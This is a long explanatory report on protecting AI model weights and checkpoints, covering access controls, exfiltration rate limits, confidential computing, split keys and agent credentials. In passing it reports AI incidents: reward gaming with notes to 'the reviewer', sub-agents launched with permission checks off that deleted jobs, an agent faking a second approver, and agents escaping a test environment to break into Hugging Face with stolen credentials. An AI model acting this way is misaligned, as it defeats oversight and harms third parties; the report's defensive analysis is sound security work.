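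The tightening reportedly accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If that happened, neither tents nor two-party approval would have prevented it, because distillation requires only the answers that a company sells to its customers. OpenAI may still have had other good reasons for the new controls.

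In a June 2024 post about its research infrastructure, OpenAI wrote that access to storage holding sensitive weights required approval from more than one person, and that its research environment allowed outgoing connections only to listed destinations. It also reported that an outside consultancy had tested the environment by simulating an attack, but it did not publish the findings.

### Comparing the companies

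| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach weights | Plan (2024): temporary access for named tasks, and tools that make direct access unnecessary | Company account (2024): restricted storage for sensitive weights |
| Two-party approval | Company account (2025): required for access to weights | Company account (2024): required for access to storage holding sensitive weights |
| Limits on outgoing data | Company account (2025): limits on the rate of transfer | Company account (2024) and press (2025): connections blocked unless approved |
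| Separation of projects | Plan (2024): compartments by type of asset and role | Press (2025): separate tents, later refined |
| Outside checks | Company account (2026): embedded evaluators and outside reviews of risk reports | Company account (2024): simulated attack by a consultancy |

The table includes no published results on how often a control stopped a simulated thief. The two companies limit outgoing data in different ways. A list of approved destinations restricts where data can go, while a limit on the transfer rate gives staff time to notice a large file leaving, even if it is going to an approved address.

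Google DeepMind publishes less detail of this kind. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* gives its security recommendations as RAND levels, with higher levels for models that have more dangerous abilities. Readers can easily compare these targets with RAND's advice, but cannot learn from them how many employees can open a weight file or whether a second person has to agree.

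GovAI counts 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted safety frameworks of this general type. Public discussion of these documents mostly concerns when a model becomes dangerous enough to need more protection, so the everyday question of who may copy a checkpoint is left to internal rules.

Outside audits could help, provided the auditors examine those rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes procedures for choosing external reviewers of the company's risk reports and giving them access. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

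Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic has also embedded staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with "employee-like access" to its models. An evaluator who works inside the company is much more likely than one who reads a report to notice that people routinely bypass a rule. But each evaluator is also another insider, so Sagan's warning about extra guards applies. Evaluators can do most of their work without permission to copy the weights, and withholding that permission would keep the added risk small.

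### The training run that Anthropic delayed

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January for security reasons. This was a large and unusually visible delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data.

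*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the central passage of Amodei's statement. His two main reasons for the pause were to improve the security of the new model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for US companies that are rarely more than a few months apart.

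It makes sense to improve security before pretraining starts, because a run produces valuable checkpoints long before the model is finished, and controls added later cannot recover a stolen checkpoint. Moving a half-finished run to a more secure network could also be slow and risky.

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, inference and reinforcement learning (a later stage of training that rewards good outputs) to alignment and related work. Customers could keep using the existing models, so the decision was much narrower than the 2004 stoppage at Los Alamos, which halted nearly all work.

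The six-week delay is a poor measure of how much access controls slow development. Anthropic has not said how much of that time went to security and how much to alignment, and much of the security work was probably one-time construction. The slowdown would be serious if every new model required the same pause. A company that normally started a new run every 26 weeks would start one every 32 weeks, which means 19 percent fewer runs over the long term.

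Progress would probably fall by less than that, because researchers can use the time for smaller experiments. The delay is also far shorter than some forecasters want. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks of AI very small would require many years of slowdown.

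Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it has not published the tests it will use to judge that progress. If pretraining begins on time in January, outsiders will not know whether the security work succeeded or the company lowered its expectations.

Johnson also reports that Anthropic limited employees' use of one new model while it strengthened monitoring, and will experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses new frontier models to train later ones. Limits on employees' use could affect daily research more than the pretraining delay, since Anthropic's staff rely on its models for much of their work.

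### Commercial weights inside a weapons laboratory

According to the news site Vox, quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, for installation on the Venado supercomputer.

The two organizations had agreed on the project that January. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* explains that the company would work with Microsoft to install an OpenAI model on Venado for researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) had moved Venado to a classified network by 28 August, when it announced that o3 was running. NNSA (2025) said the purpose was to speed up science related to national security.

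Physical delivery is in some ways safer than sending the file through a network, because the couriers know where every copy is during the trip and a thief would have to take a briefcase from armed guards. The method suits a finished model that a customer will run for months, but it would be impractical for a research team that saves a new checkpoint every hour.

Gary Grider, who helps run supercomputing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for the model was immediately overwhelming and that people became dependent on it surprisingly fast. The scientists using it did not need the weight file. Their experience shows that a finished model can be heavily used behind strict security, but it is less informative about developers who train new models, because they have to change the weights.

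Public accounts do not establish who controls the weights on Venado. The laboratory almost certainly has physical custody, since the government owns the computer and Triad, the contractor that runs Los Alamos, operates it. Laboratory administrators decide who may log in. OpenAI presumably still owns the model and can limit its use by contract. The company wrote that researchers with security clearances would advise on safety and review uses related to nuclear security.

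OpenAI's technical control is harder to judge. If the files on Venado are encrypted and only OpenAI or Microsoft can release the key, laboratory administrators may be able to run the model but not copy it in usable form. If the laboratory has the key, OpenAI is trusting Los Alamos much as Los Alamos trusts its own system administrators. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has publicly described such an arrangement.

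OpenAI would also have difficulty taking its weights back. Storage devices that have been part of a classified system generally stay classified, so a courier could not just collect the drives. The laboratory could delete the weights or destroy the drives, and someone with the right clearance would have to confirm this for OpenAI.

Control becomes more complicated if the laboratory trains the model on its own data. A version of o3 trained on weapon designs might reveal them in its answers, and the laboratory would have to treat the new weights as Restricted Data. Most OpenAI employees could not legally see those weights, even though OpenAI would have built most of the model.

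The model creates a need-to-know problem even without further training. DOE's weapon data order requires a network's controls to enforce need to know for the specific information a user opens. Suppose an assistant can search 500 reports, and a user has permission to read 50 of them. If the assistant draws on the other 450 to write an answer, it reveals restricted information even though the user never opened those reports. The software therefore has to apply each user's permissions before the model reads anything.

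More installations are likely. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) describes the Los Alamos work as part of the Genesis Mission, a $320 million DOE program that aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The executive order that launched the mission in November 2025 requires vetting of users and collaborators, cybersecurity standards for partners outside the government, and compliance with classification and export rules. It also calls for policies on who owns and may license the resulting inventions.

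These terms apply to everyone who joins the mission's shared computing platform. They do not specify who holds the keys to a company's weights on a particular machine, so DOE and each developer still have to agree on that.

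## Applying the controls to weights, checkpoints and training data

Laboratory controls suit some of an AI developer's assets much better than others. A guarded server can let hundreds of people use a model while almost nobody copies it, but it can't protect an idea this way, because anyone who understands the idea already has a copy.

The table compares five assets at a hypothetical developer with 500 technical staff, including 200 researchers. The user counts are illustrative because AI companies do not publish them. The sizes assume a trillion weights, 15 trillion tokens of text and a million lines of code.

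| Asset | Size | Daily users | Can people use it without copying it? | Nearest laboratory control | Research the control would slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | 1 to 2 terabytes | 500 through a server, 30 directly | Yes, for most work | Diskless computers, with files kept on a central server | New ways to alter or inspect a model |
| Checkpoints | 14 terabytes each, with optimizer data | 50 | Yes, if jobs run where the checkpoints are | Central media libraries and regular counts | Studies of how abilities develop in training |
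| Training data | 60 terabytes | 80 | Mostly, since a server can search and filter it | A second signature on changes to nuclear material records | Remixing data and tracing where a model learned something |
| Training code | 40 megabytes | 300 | Hardly, because engineers must read and edit it | Sigma 18's light rules for design codes | Almost everything |
| Algorithmic secrets | A sentence to a few pages | 200 | No | Sigma 14 and 15 authorizations for named people | Choosing experiments and combining ideas |

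Weights suit these controls best because many people use them but few need access to the file. They are also easier to protect on a central server than a weapon design is, because a scientist who sees a drawing on a screen learns the design, whereas a researcher who reads a thousand of a model's answers learns very little about its weights.

Checkpoints need the same protection, but there are more of them. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model because the model was learning to game its rewards. Staff had noticed it writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one. They restarted from a checkpoint saved before the behavior appeared. This required keeping the checkpoint but not copying it out of the cluster. A developer can therefore keep useful checkpoints in one place and delete the rest on a schedule, much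 as Los Alamos did with its disks.

For training data, tampering may be a bigger danger than theft. One megabyte of planted text makes up one part in 60 million of a 60-terabyte collection, so nobody would find it by browsing. Requiring a second person to approve changes would help against an employee who edits the collection, but much of the text comes from outside the company. Under the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, all outside data would stay in a physically separate staging area until software had screened it, and people would review what the software flagged. The task force concedes that current screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

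Training code is small, and hundreds of people edit it. DOE faced the same problem with its weapon design codes and left them open to cleared staff who needed them. An AI developer could do the same with most of its code and move the few sensitive parts, such as the full list of settings for the newest training run, into a restricted file. Each setting might reveal little alone, but the full list could reveal more, as with the separate documents under Sigma 18's compilation rule.

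The only laboratory control that fits algorithmic secrets is limiting who hears them. Szilard blamed this kind of restriction for delays, so a developer should probably reserve it for a few findings that would greatly help a rival and that most of its researchers don't need.

### Sending the work to the weights

A researcher can use a model's weights without having a copy of them by sending a job to a guarded cluster, which runs it and returns only the results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that all software using a model's weights do so through a narrow, hardened interface of this kind.

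Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, need to see more than its answers. They may want to record the signals passing through one layer, change some of them and see how the output differs. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues built a service for doing this remotely (*NNsight and NDIF*, 2024). A researcher writes the experiment on an ordinary computer, and the software turns it into a description of which internal values to read or change. A shared cluster then runs the experiment on a large model already loaded in memory.

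The service hosts models whose weights are public, so it does not have to prevent theft. A company with secret weights would have to restrict what researchers can request. Otherwise, a researcher could write an experiment that returned the weights one layer at a time.

Results can also be too big to send out. Suppose a model represents each token at each layer with 10,000 two-byte numbers. Recording one layer for a million tokens produces 20 gigabytes. If the cluster may send out only 100 kilobytes a second, the transfer takes more than two days. The researcher would do better to run the analysis inside the cluster and export a chart.

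Google DeepMind's report cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker can gradually recover a model's approximate weights or details of its design by querying it through its public interface. Keeping the weights on a guarded server does not prevent this or distillation, so the company also has to limit the number of queries and watch for unusual patterns in them.

### Confidential computing

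On an ordinary server, the weights are unencrypted in memory while the model runs, and a system administrator with enough privileges can read them. Confidential computing prevents this by using a special processor that keeps part of its memory encrypted and isolated, so that even the operating system cannot read it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how to run a model in such a protected area. The company first encrypts the weights. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software in the protected area and signs the measurement, a step called attestation. A key service compares the measurement with those of approved programs and releases the decryption key only if one matches. The program then decrypts the weights and runs the model, both inside the protected area.

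With this protection, an administrator can still restart the server or replace a broken part, but can't read the weights while doing so. For models that need RAND's two highest security levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer may want to protect the weights this way from the start of pretraining, so that its own staff never have direct access. But their guide covers only inference, and they warn that an insecure backup could defeat the arrangement.

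The same method can protect weights on somebody else's computer. NVIDIA's *Scope* describes a design for delivering an encrypted model to a customer who can run it but never receives readable weights. A similar design could settle who controls a company's model on a government supercomputer such as Venado, if the government accepted a machine whose contents it could not fully inspect.

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that confidential computing slows inference only slightly. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran models on NVIDIA's H100 chips and found that throughput fell by 4 to 8 percent, and by less when the chips handled larger batches or longer inputs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the newer B200 chips:

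| Work | Hardware | Loss of speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | H100 | 4 to 8 percent | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Inference, well configured | B200 | 1 to 3 percent | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, badly configured | B200 | 30 to 40 percent | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | Eight B200s in one machine | 10 to 13 percent | Asad and Grunseid |

Asad and Grunseid ran each model on the same machine with the protection on and off, so hardware differences cannot explain their results. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in low figures, but they also published the high figures and explained their causes.

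The slowdown comes mainly from sending every instruction from the processor to the graphics chip through an encrypted channel, which raises the time per instruction from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions for each step of text generation, the protection lengthened a step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. Engineers can avoid nearly all of this loss by bundling the instructions so that the chip receives them all at once. When the researchers did this, a step took 2.59 milliseconds with protection and 2.50 without.

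*EnclaveX* (2026) reports that a system for verifying the software added no slowdown beyond that of the protected virtual machine it ran in. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady gap in throughput between running with and without protection, but the larger of its two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous users when protection was on. A company may therefore need some spare chips for busy hours.

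The training slowdown is harder to avoid because it comes entirely from encrypting traffic between chips. At 10 to 13 percent, a 100-day run would take roughly 110 to 115 days. Asad and Grunseid measured only one machine, but a large run uses many. They expect protection to be harder across several machines, so their figure may be too low for a frontier model.

They also did not test whether the protection works. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks, side channels (indirect clues such as timing or power use) and a compromised administrator of the key service. The last exclusion matters most for insider theft, because an administrator who can add a program to the approved list could write one that copies the weights, and the hardware would then decrypt the weights for that program.

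### Dividing a key among several people

A company can close this gap by ensuring that no single administrator can release the key or approve a program. The simple way to split a cryptographic key is to give two people a random-looking string each, but this fails if either person is ill or loses their string. A more flexible method gives shares to several custodians and lets any large enough group of them recover the key.

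Suppose the company wants any two of three custodians to be able to recover the key. It treats the key as the starting value of a straight line. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at every step, the custodians receive the values after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16. The first two custodians can subtract 10 from 13 to find that the line rises by 3, then subtract 3 from 10 to get 7. A custodian who has only the 13 cannot work out the key, because a line from any starting value could pass through that point. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock, so one custodian's value reveals nothing about the key.

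To require three people, the company uses a curve that three points determine. Requiring any three of five custodians can be both more reliable and safer than requiring both of two. If each custodian is independently reachable 90 percent of the time, at least three of the five are reachable 99 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for both of two. A thief also has to recruit three people instead of two.

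The custodians should send their key shares directly to the protected area to be combined there. If they combine the shares on someone's laptop, the laptop's owner has the whole key. The SL5 Task Force recommends either split keys or an approval system that requires several people. It also recommends that at least one specially vetted custodian take part in every two-approval operation involving weights.

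A split key controls when the weights become available, but not what is done with them afterward. Once the custodians have released the key, the server may run for weeks, so the company also needs signed approvals for the programs that run on the server and the files that leave it. A colleague who approves an export should digitally sign the file's fingerprint, its destination and an expiry time. If the approval covers just "a checkpoint for the evaluation team", the requester can swap in a different file afterward.

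### Splitting the weights themselves

A developer could also divide the weight file among several stores run by different administrators. If each of four stores holds a quarter of the model's layers, an administrator who steals one quarter can't run the model. The Manhattan Project split factory blueprints in a similar way. The weakness, which Sigma 18's compilation rule shares, is that anyone with permission to read all four stores can collect the pieces.

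Splitting the weights also protects them only in storage. To answer a prompt, the company has to load all the layers into memory, usually on a group of closely connected chips. An administrator of that group may be able to copy all the weights at once. Putting the layers on machines with separate administrators would avoid this, but the machines would then have to exchange data across a security boundary for every token.

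Splitting the file across four stores also makes it less reliably available. If each store is independently available 99.9 percent of the time, all four are available together only 99.6 percent of the time. Backups solve that problem but create more copies to guard. Encrypting the whole file and splitting its short key gives similar protection in storage and is much easier, so splitting the file makes sense mainly as an extra precaution for archived models.

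### Work that still needs direct access

Some research has to change the weights or look closely at how a program handles them. The SL5 Task Force puts training, fine-tuning and interpretability research in this group, along with inference. Its draft standard confines such work to "Weight Enclaves", isolated systems that run only tested and signed code. The standard bans interactive coding there, so a researcher could not type a command, look at the result and try another.

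Having to get each change tested and signed would be a serious burden for anyone tracking down a fault. A researcher who tries 20 small changes in a day and waits 30 minutes for each would spend ten hours waiting. Interpretability research is often exploratory in the same way, because researchers use an odd signal in one layer to decide where to look next.

Confidential computing also makes debugging harder. Asad and Grunseid explain that NVIDIA's system turns off detailed profiling, which engineers use to find out why a program is slow, because a profiler could leak protected data. One of the usual timing functions can return negative numbers. The researchers had to use other clocks and turned on a special debug mode for some measurements.

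Engineers can do much of their debugging and performance work without the real weights. A program's speed depends mainly on the model's size and very little on the values of its weights, so they can look for a slow step using a full-sized model filled with random numbers. They can reproduce many other faults on a small model that isn't worth stealing. The hardest cases are faults that appear only after weeks of full-scale training, because they may depend on the exact values in the latest checkpoint.

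For those cases, a company could provide a monitored room where an engineer works directly on the checkpoint beside a colleague who understands the task. This would be a true two-person rule. It would be expensive if people used the room every day, but quite cheap if they needed it a few times a month. The draft standard requires two authorized people in the secure areas that house such systems, but it does not allow interactive work on the weights even when both are present.

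New training methods are a more lasting problem, because the maintainers of the approved tools may have to add an operation before an experiment can start. Developing the method on a small, unprotected model first would shorten the wait, but some methods that work well on small models fail on large ones.

### How long it takes to steal a trillion weights

A limit on outgoing data works even if the company does not know how a thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

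Take an illustrative limit of 100 kilobytes a second and a model with a trillion weights stored in one byte each. The file is a trillion bytes. Dividing by 100,000 bytes a second gives 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. The same limit has very different effects on other files:

| What leaves | Size | Time at 100 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| One page of text | 3 kilobytes | 0.03 seconds |
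| Design file | 10 megabytes | 100 seconds |
| Training code | 40 megabytes | Under 7 minutes |
| Weights at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 116 days |
| Weights at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 231 days |
| Full checkpoint | 14 terabytes | 4.4 years |
| Training data | 60 terabytes | 19 years |

The limit therefore protects weights, checkpoints and training data well, a large collection of documents to some extent, and code or an idea that fits on a page hardly at all. It would be nearly useless for weapons data, because a design file that took decades of work could leave in less than two minutes.

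The theft would take 116 days only if the thief used the entire allowance, which would block everyone else's results and lead to complaints within hours. A thief who used at most 5 percent of the allowance to avoid attention would need more than six years, and by then the model would probably be worthless.

A thief can also shorten the time by compressing each weight to half a byte, which cuts 116 days to 58 with some loss of quality. If ten clusters each hold a copy and have their own limit, a thief with access to all of them could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in 12 days, even without compression. The company should therefore count the traffic from all its clusters together and keep the number of copies small.

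The limit must also allow legitimate work. At four bytes per token, 100 kilobytes a second carries 25,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for a research group reading text. A popular public service might send a million tokens a second, or 4 megabytes, and a limit that high would let a terabyte out in under three days. The SL5 Task Force accepts that its hardware-enforced limits work only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need, and it requires other controls for models that are not.

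Text compresses better than weights, so a company could compress its model's answers and lower the limit without slowing users down. If the answers shrink to a quarter of their size, the limit can fall to 25 kilobytes a second, and copying the weights out would take 463 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further for the most capable models. A weaker model outside the boundary would ask the stronger model inside a few narrow questions, then write the full answer itself. Ten yes-or-no replies would carry only ten bits across the boundary.

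Sometimes a company has to move weights to another site. Under the draft standard, any transfer over the limit would travel on encrypted physical media. The company would then have to track disks, which Los Alamos found difficult, though a thief would also need the key to read a stolen disk. The task force acknowledges that this rule could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

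Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte" but has not published how fast it lets data leave. Slowing a transfer helps only if someone is monitoring it, and investigating an alarm four months later would be too late.

### What approvals cost

The staff time needed for two-party approval depends mostly on what needs approval. Suppose 200 researchers each make five requests a day, such as loading a checkpoint or starting a job, and each request takes ten minutes of a second person's time. Approvals would then take about 167 hours a day, the equivalent of 21 full-time staff working eight-hour days.

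Now suppose researchers can load checkpoints and run jobs inside the guarded cluster without approval, and need approval only to export a file or change someone's permissions. Each researcher makes one export a week and one permission change every 20 working days. All of these inputs are illustrative.

| Rule | Requests a day | Full-time staff needed | Share of the researchers' total time |
|---|---|---|---|
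| Approve every request | 1,000 | 20.8 | 10.4 percent |
| Approve exports and permission changes | 50 | 1.0 | 0.5 percent |

If the researchers approved one another's requests, the first rule would take up about a tenth of the group's working time, which is far more than security measures ordinarily require but well short of crippling. The second rule would take very little time. These figures exclude the requester's wait, which could easily be longer than ten minutes. An average wait of one hour would add about 2 percent to the length of a two-day experiment.

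The second rule may also catch more thefts. Over 250 working days, the first rule produces 250,000 requests and the second produces 12,500, so reviewers would have to find a single theft among 20 times as many requests under the first rule. They would probably start approving requests after a glance. At 30 seconds each, reviewing all 1,000 requests a day would take about one full-time employee, the same as reviewing the 50 important ones carefully.

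Anthropic has seen reviewers make this kind of mistake with training environments, the tasks on which it trains models by trial and error. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments, and people decided what to do about each one. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed a flag as a false alarm, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. When the company stopped changes for about a month to clean up, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its training mix. Neither finding gives an error rate for reviewers, but they suggest that human review does little good when there are too many decisions to make.

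Requiring approval only for exports leaves models open to sabotage, because an insider can damage a model without taking anything out. The company should therefore also require approval before altered weights or data go into a product or a major training run. That happens much less often than loading a checkpoint, so it would add few approvals to the total.

Time limits on access take little effort to add to the other controls. Anthropic makes people with high-level access to its cloud systems prove their identity again every hour, which gives a thief who steals a login less time to use it. This does not stop theft by an employee who is entitled to log in.

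### AI agents with credentials

AI agents now do a large part of the work at AI companies, and many need credentials such as passwords or digital keys to do it. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) began a series for NIST on why agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued it. If an agent works under its user's name, no one can tell from the logs whether the user or the agent took an action.

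DOE defines need to know as a determination about a person, so the term does not strictly apply to an AI agent, but a company can apply the same test to the agent's task. An agent evaluating one checkpoint needs to send prompts to that checkpoint for a few hours. It does not need the other 99 checkpoints, the training data or permission to export anything, even if the researcher who started it has all of these.

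Need-to-know is in one respect easier to enforce for an AI agent than for a human. A scientist who leaves a project still remembers its secrets, but a company can end an agent's session, cancel its credentials and start the next task with a fresh copy that retains nothing from the previous one. The company also has to control the agent's notes and logs, because the next agent may read them.

Agents often start other agents, and permissions can grow in the process. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's report of that name, describes how an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off. The company found out when one of the sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only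 its own jobs, but had no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the sub-agents from skipping the checks.

A sub-agent should never have more permissions than the agent that started it, and that agent should never have more than its task requires. Software should enforce both rules, because an instruction in a prompt is easy to forget or override. Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights.

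An AI agent should not count as the second person in a two-party approval. If the requester and the approver are copies of the same model, they are likely to make the same mistakes, much like two human checkers whose judgments are far from independent. A misleading file that fools one will probably fool the other. A company also cannot hold an agent responsible afterward the way it can an employee.

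An agent can also pretend to be two parties. The same commentary describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It used a second account it controlled to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. The testers had removed the model's normal safeguards and given it internet access, so the test does not show how often agents would do this in ordinary use, but it does show that two accounts do not prove that two independent parties are involved. For the same reason, an employee who approves a request from their own agent should count as one person.

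A company could still have an agent read every export request and block any that look suspicious, while requiring a human colleague to approve the rest. If the agent misses a theft, the colleague may catch it, so the company is no worse off than it would be without the agent, unless the colleague becomes careless because the agent has already checked. If the agent blocks a legitimate request, it only delays the export.

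Agents make it even more important to limit what needs approval. If each of the 200 researchers runs ten agents, and each agent makes five requests a day, the company has 10,000 extra requests to review daily. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take another 208 full-time staff, more than the entire research group. The SL5 Task Force proposes letting AI systems run experiments in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves, without full human review of the code. If only researchers can request file exports or permission changes for these agents, the number of human approvals will depend on how many results people want to take out, regardless of how many experiments the agents run.

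## Arguments over secrecy, safety research and oversight

Requiring a second person to approve exports of model weights adds little work, but it is much harder to decide how freely researchers may discuss their ideas and who outside the company may check its work. Nobody has measured what an AI developer gains or loses by restricting either, so the debate rests largely on predictions about spies, rival companies and governments.

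### The case for weapons-laboratory secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for strict secrecy in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would soon do most AI research and that the first country to reach that point could gain a decisive military lead. The essay argued that China would therefore try very hard to steal the technology, and that a startup could not keep out a determined intelligence service. It called for isolated data centers, intense vetting, work in secure rooms, strict compartments and approval by several people for important actions.

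Aschenbrenner considered protecting algorithmic secrets even more urgent than protecting weights at the time, because developers were already working out the methods for later, more powerful models. The essay also argued that secrecy helps safety, because a country with a comfortable lead can slow down to fix a dangerous model, while one whose rival is only weeks behind will be tempted to press on. Aschenbrenner thought only the government could provide enough security, and expected it to eventually run AI development in some form.

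In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. It proposed long-term government contracts with AI companies, a much smaller step than nationalizing them.

Government contracts could still change who may see the research. Executive Order 13526, the main order on classification, allows officials to classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. Officials usually can't classify a company's privately funded findings under that rule. To cover them, Congress would probably have to pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which applies to new weapon data automatically.

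Such a regime would also exclude people, because a Q clearance generally requires US citizenship and many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that started the first nuclear reactor in 1942, so a strict citizenship rule would have excluded one of the Manhattan Project's most important scientists.

Whether secrecy preserves a lead depends on how much it slows the leader. Suppose tight compartments prevent leaks that would bring a rival five months closer, but slow the developer's own research by 10 percent. The developer would lose about five weeks of progress a year, so the slowdown would cancel the benefit in around four years. If compartments slowed research by a third, the benefit would be gone in 15 months.

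Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raise a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that an openly declared race for AI dominance would alarm China and could provoke it to sabotage American data centers. If they are right, a government project would need better security partly because it had made itself a more important target.

### Guarded weights and open discussion

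Other people want to lock up the weights but let researchers talk to each other, much as Oppenheimer did at Los Alamos. They argue that a thief can use the weights immediately, while ideas spread anyway and go out of date. A company that lets its researchers combine ideas may also move fast enough that a stolen idea is of little value by the time a rival can use it.

A National Academy of Sciences panel made a similar argument about Soviet spying in 1982. The panel, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, called this "security by accomplishment". It opposed restrictions on university research unless the technology met all of four tests:

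- It was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or any other source was a friendly country with equally secure controls.

If the tests are applied to China instead of the Soviet Union, a new AI training method could easily pass the first, since a company can use it in its next model. It might pass the second and third but would often fail the fourth, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek do advanced research and publish some of it. A finding that no other developer was close to making could pass all four, which would justify restricting it even by the panel's standards.

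Supporters of strict secrecy can reply that Los Alamos had at least three spies and that open discussion helped Fuchs learn things worth passing on. Open discussion therefore suits ideas that lose their value in months better than ideas that stay valuable for years. AI companies know more than outsiders about how quickly their secrets go out of date, but they have an obvious reason not to publish examples.

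Safety research is a difficult case because the same fact can be useful for both safety and performance. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and software can check this "chain of thought" for signs of bad behavior. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Richard Blumenthal cites safety researchers' warnings that technical changes in the company's GPT-6 Astra model could make such checks less useful (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). To test that claim, an outside researcher may need details of the model's design that a competitor would also want.

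### The case that compartments hide danger

Szilard complained mainly that compartments delayed the bomb. Critics of secret AI projects worry more that compartments would keep people from noticing a dangerous model or stopping the leaders who control it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that a company training very powerful AI in secret would have too few people checking whether the AI was safe. Those people would depend on the company for information, and outside experts could not correct their mistakes.

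*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar from the research organization Forethought, examines whether the United States and its allies should merge their leading AI projects. A merger could reduce racing among Western companies. A single site might be easier to guard, but it would also be a more attractive target. Davidson and Hadshar lean against merging, mainly because the project's leaders would have no Western competitor to limit their political power.

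*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which they wrote with Lukas Finnveden, explains how such leaders might seize a country. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems replaced these people, a few leaders could succeed without them. The leaders might train the systems to obey them personally, hide that loyalty, or keep the most capable models for their own use.

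Compartments would help plotters hide their work, but other security controls would hinder them. A hidden loyalty is more difficult to add to a model if a chief executive needs a second person's approval to alter it before release and an independent team can examine the training records. Forethought therefore recommends strong information security alongside transparency and wider access to powerful models. An employee can reasonably oppose secret projects and still want two-party approval for changes to weights.

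Secrecy has weakened oversight before. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman's committee on waste in military spending began asking about a huge construction project that was part of the plutonium program. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked Truman to leave it alone, and he did. Truman learned in detail what the project was for only after he became president in April 1945. Stimson was protecting a real military secret, but an official hiding fraud could have made the same request.

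A company may also restrict access to a model because the model is dangerous. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI (2026) then deactivated and encrypted an internal prototype involved in the incident and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a sensible way to prevent another break-in, but it also made the model harder to study. The company would have to restore a few researchers' access to learn why the model misbehaved.

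### Three dismissals at OpenAI

According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate.

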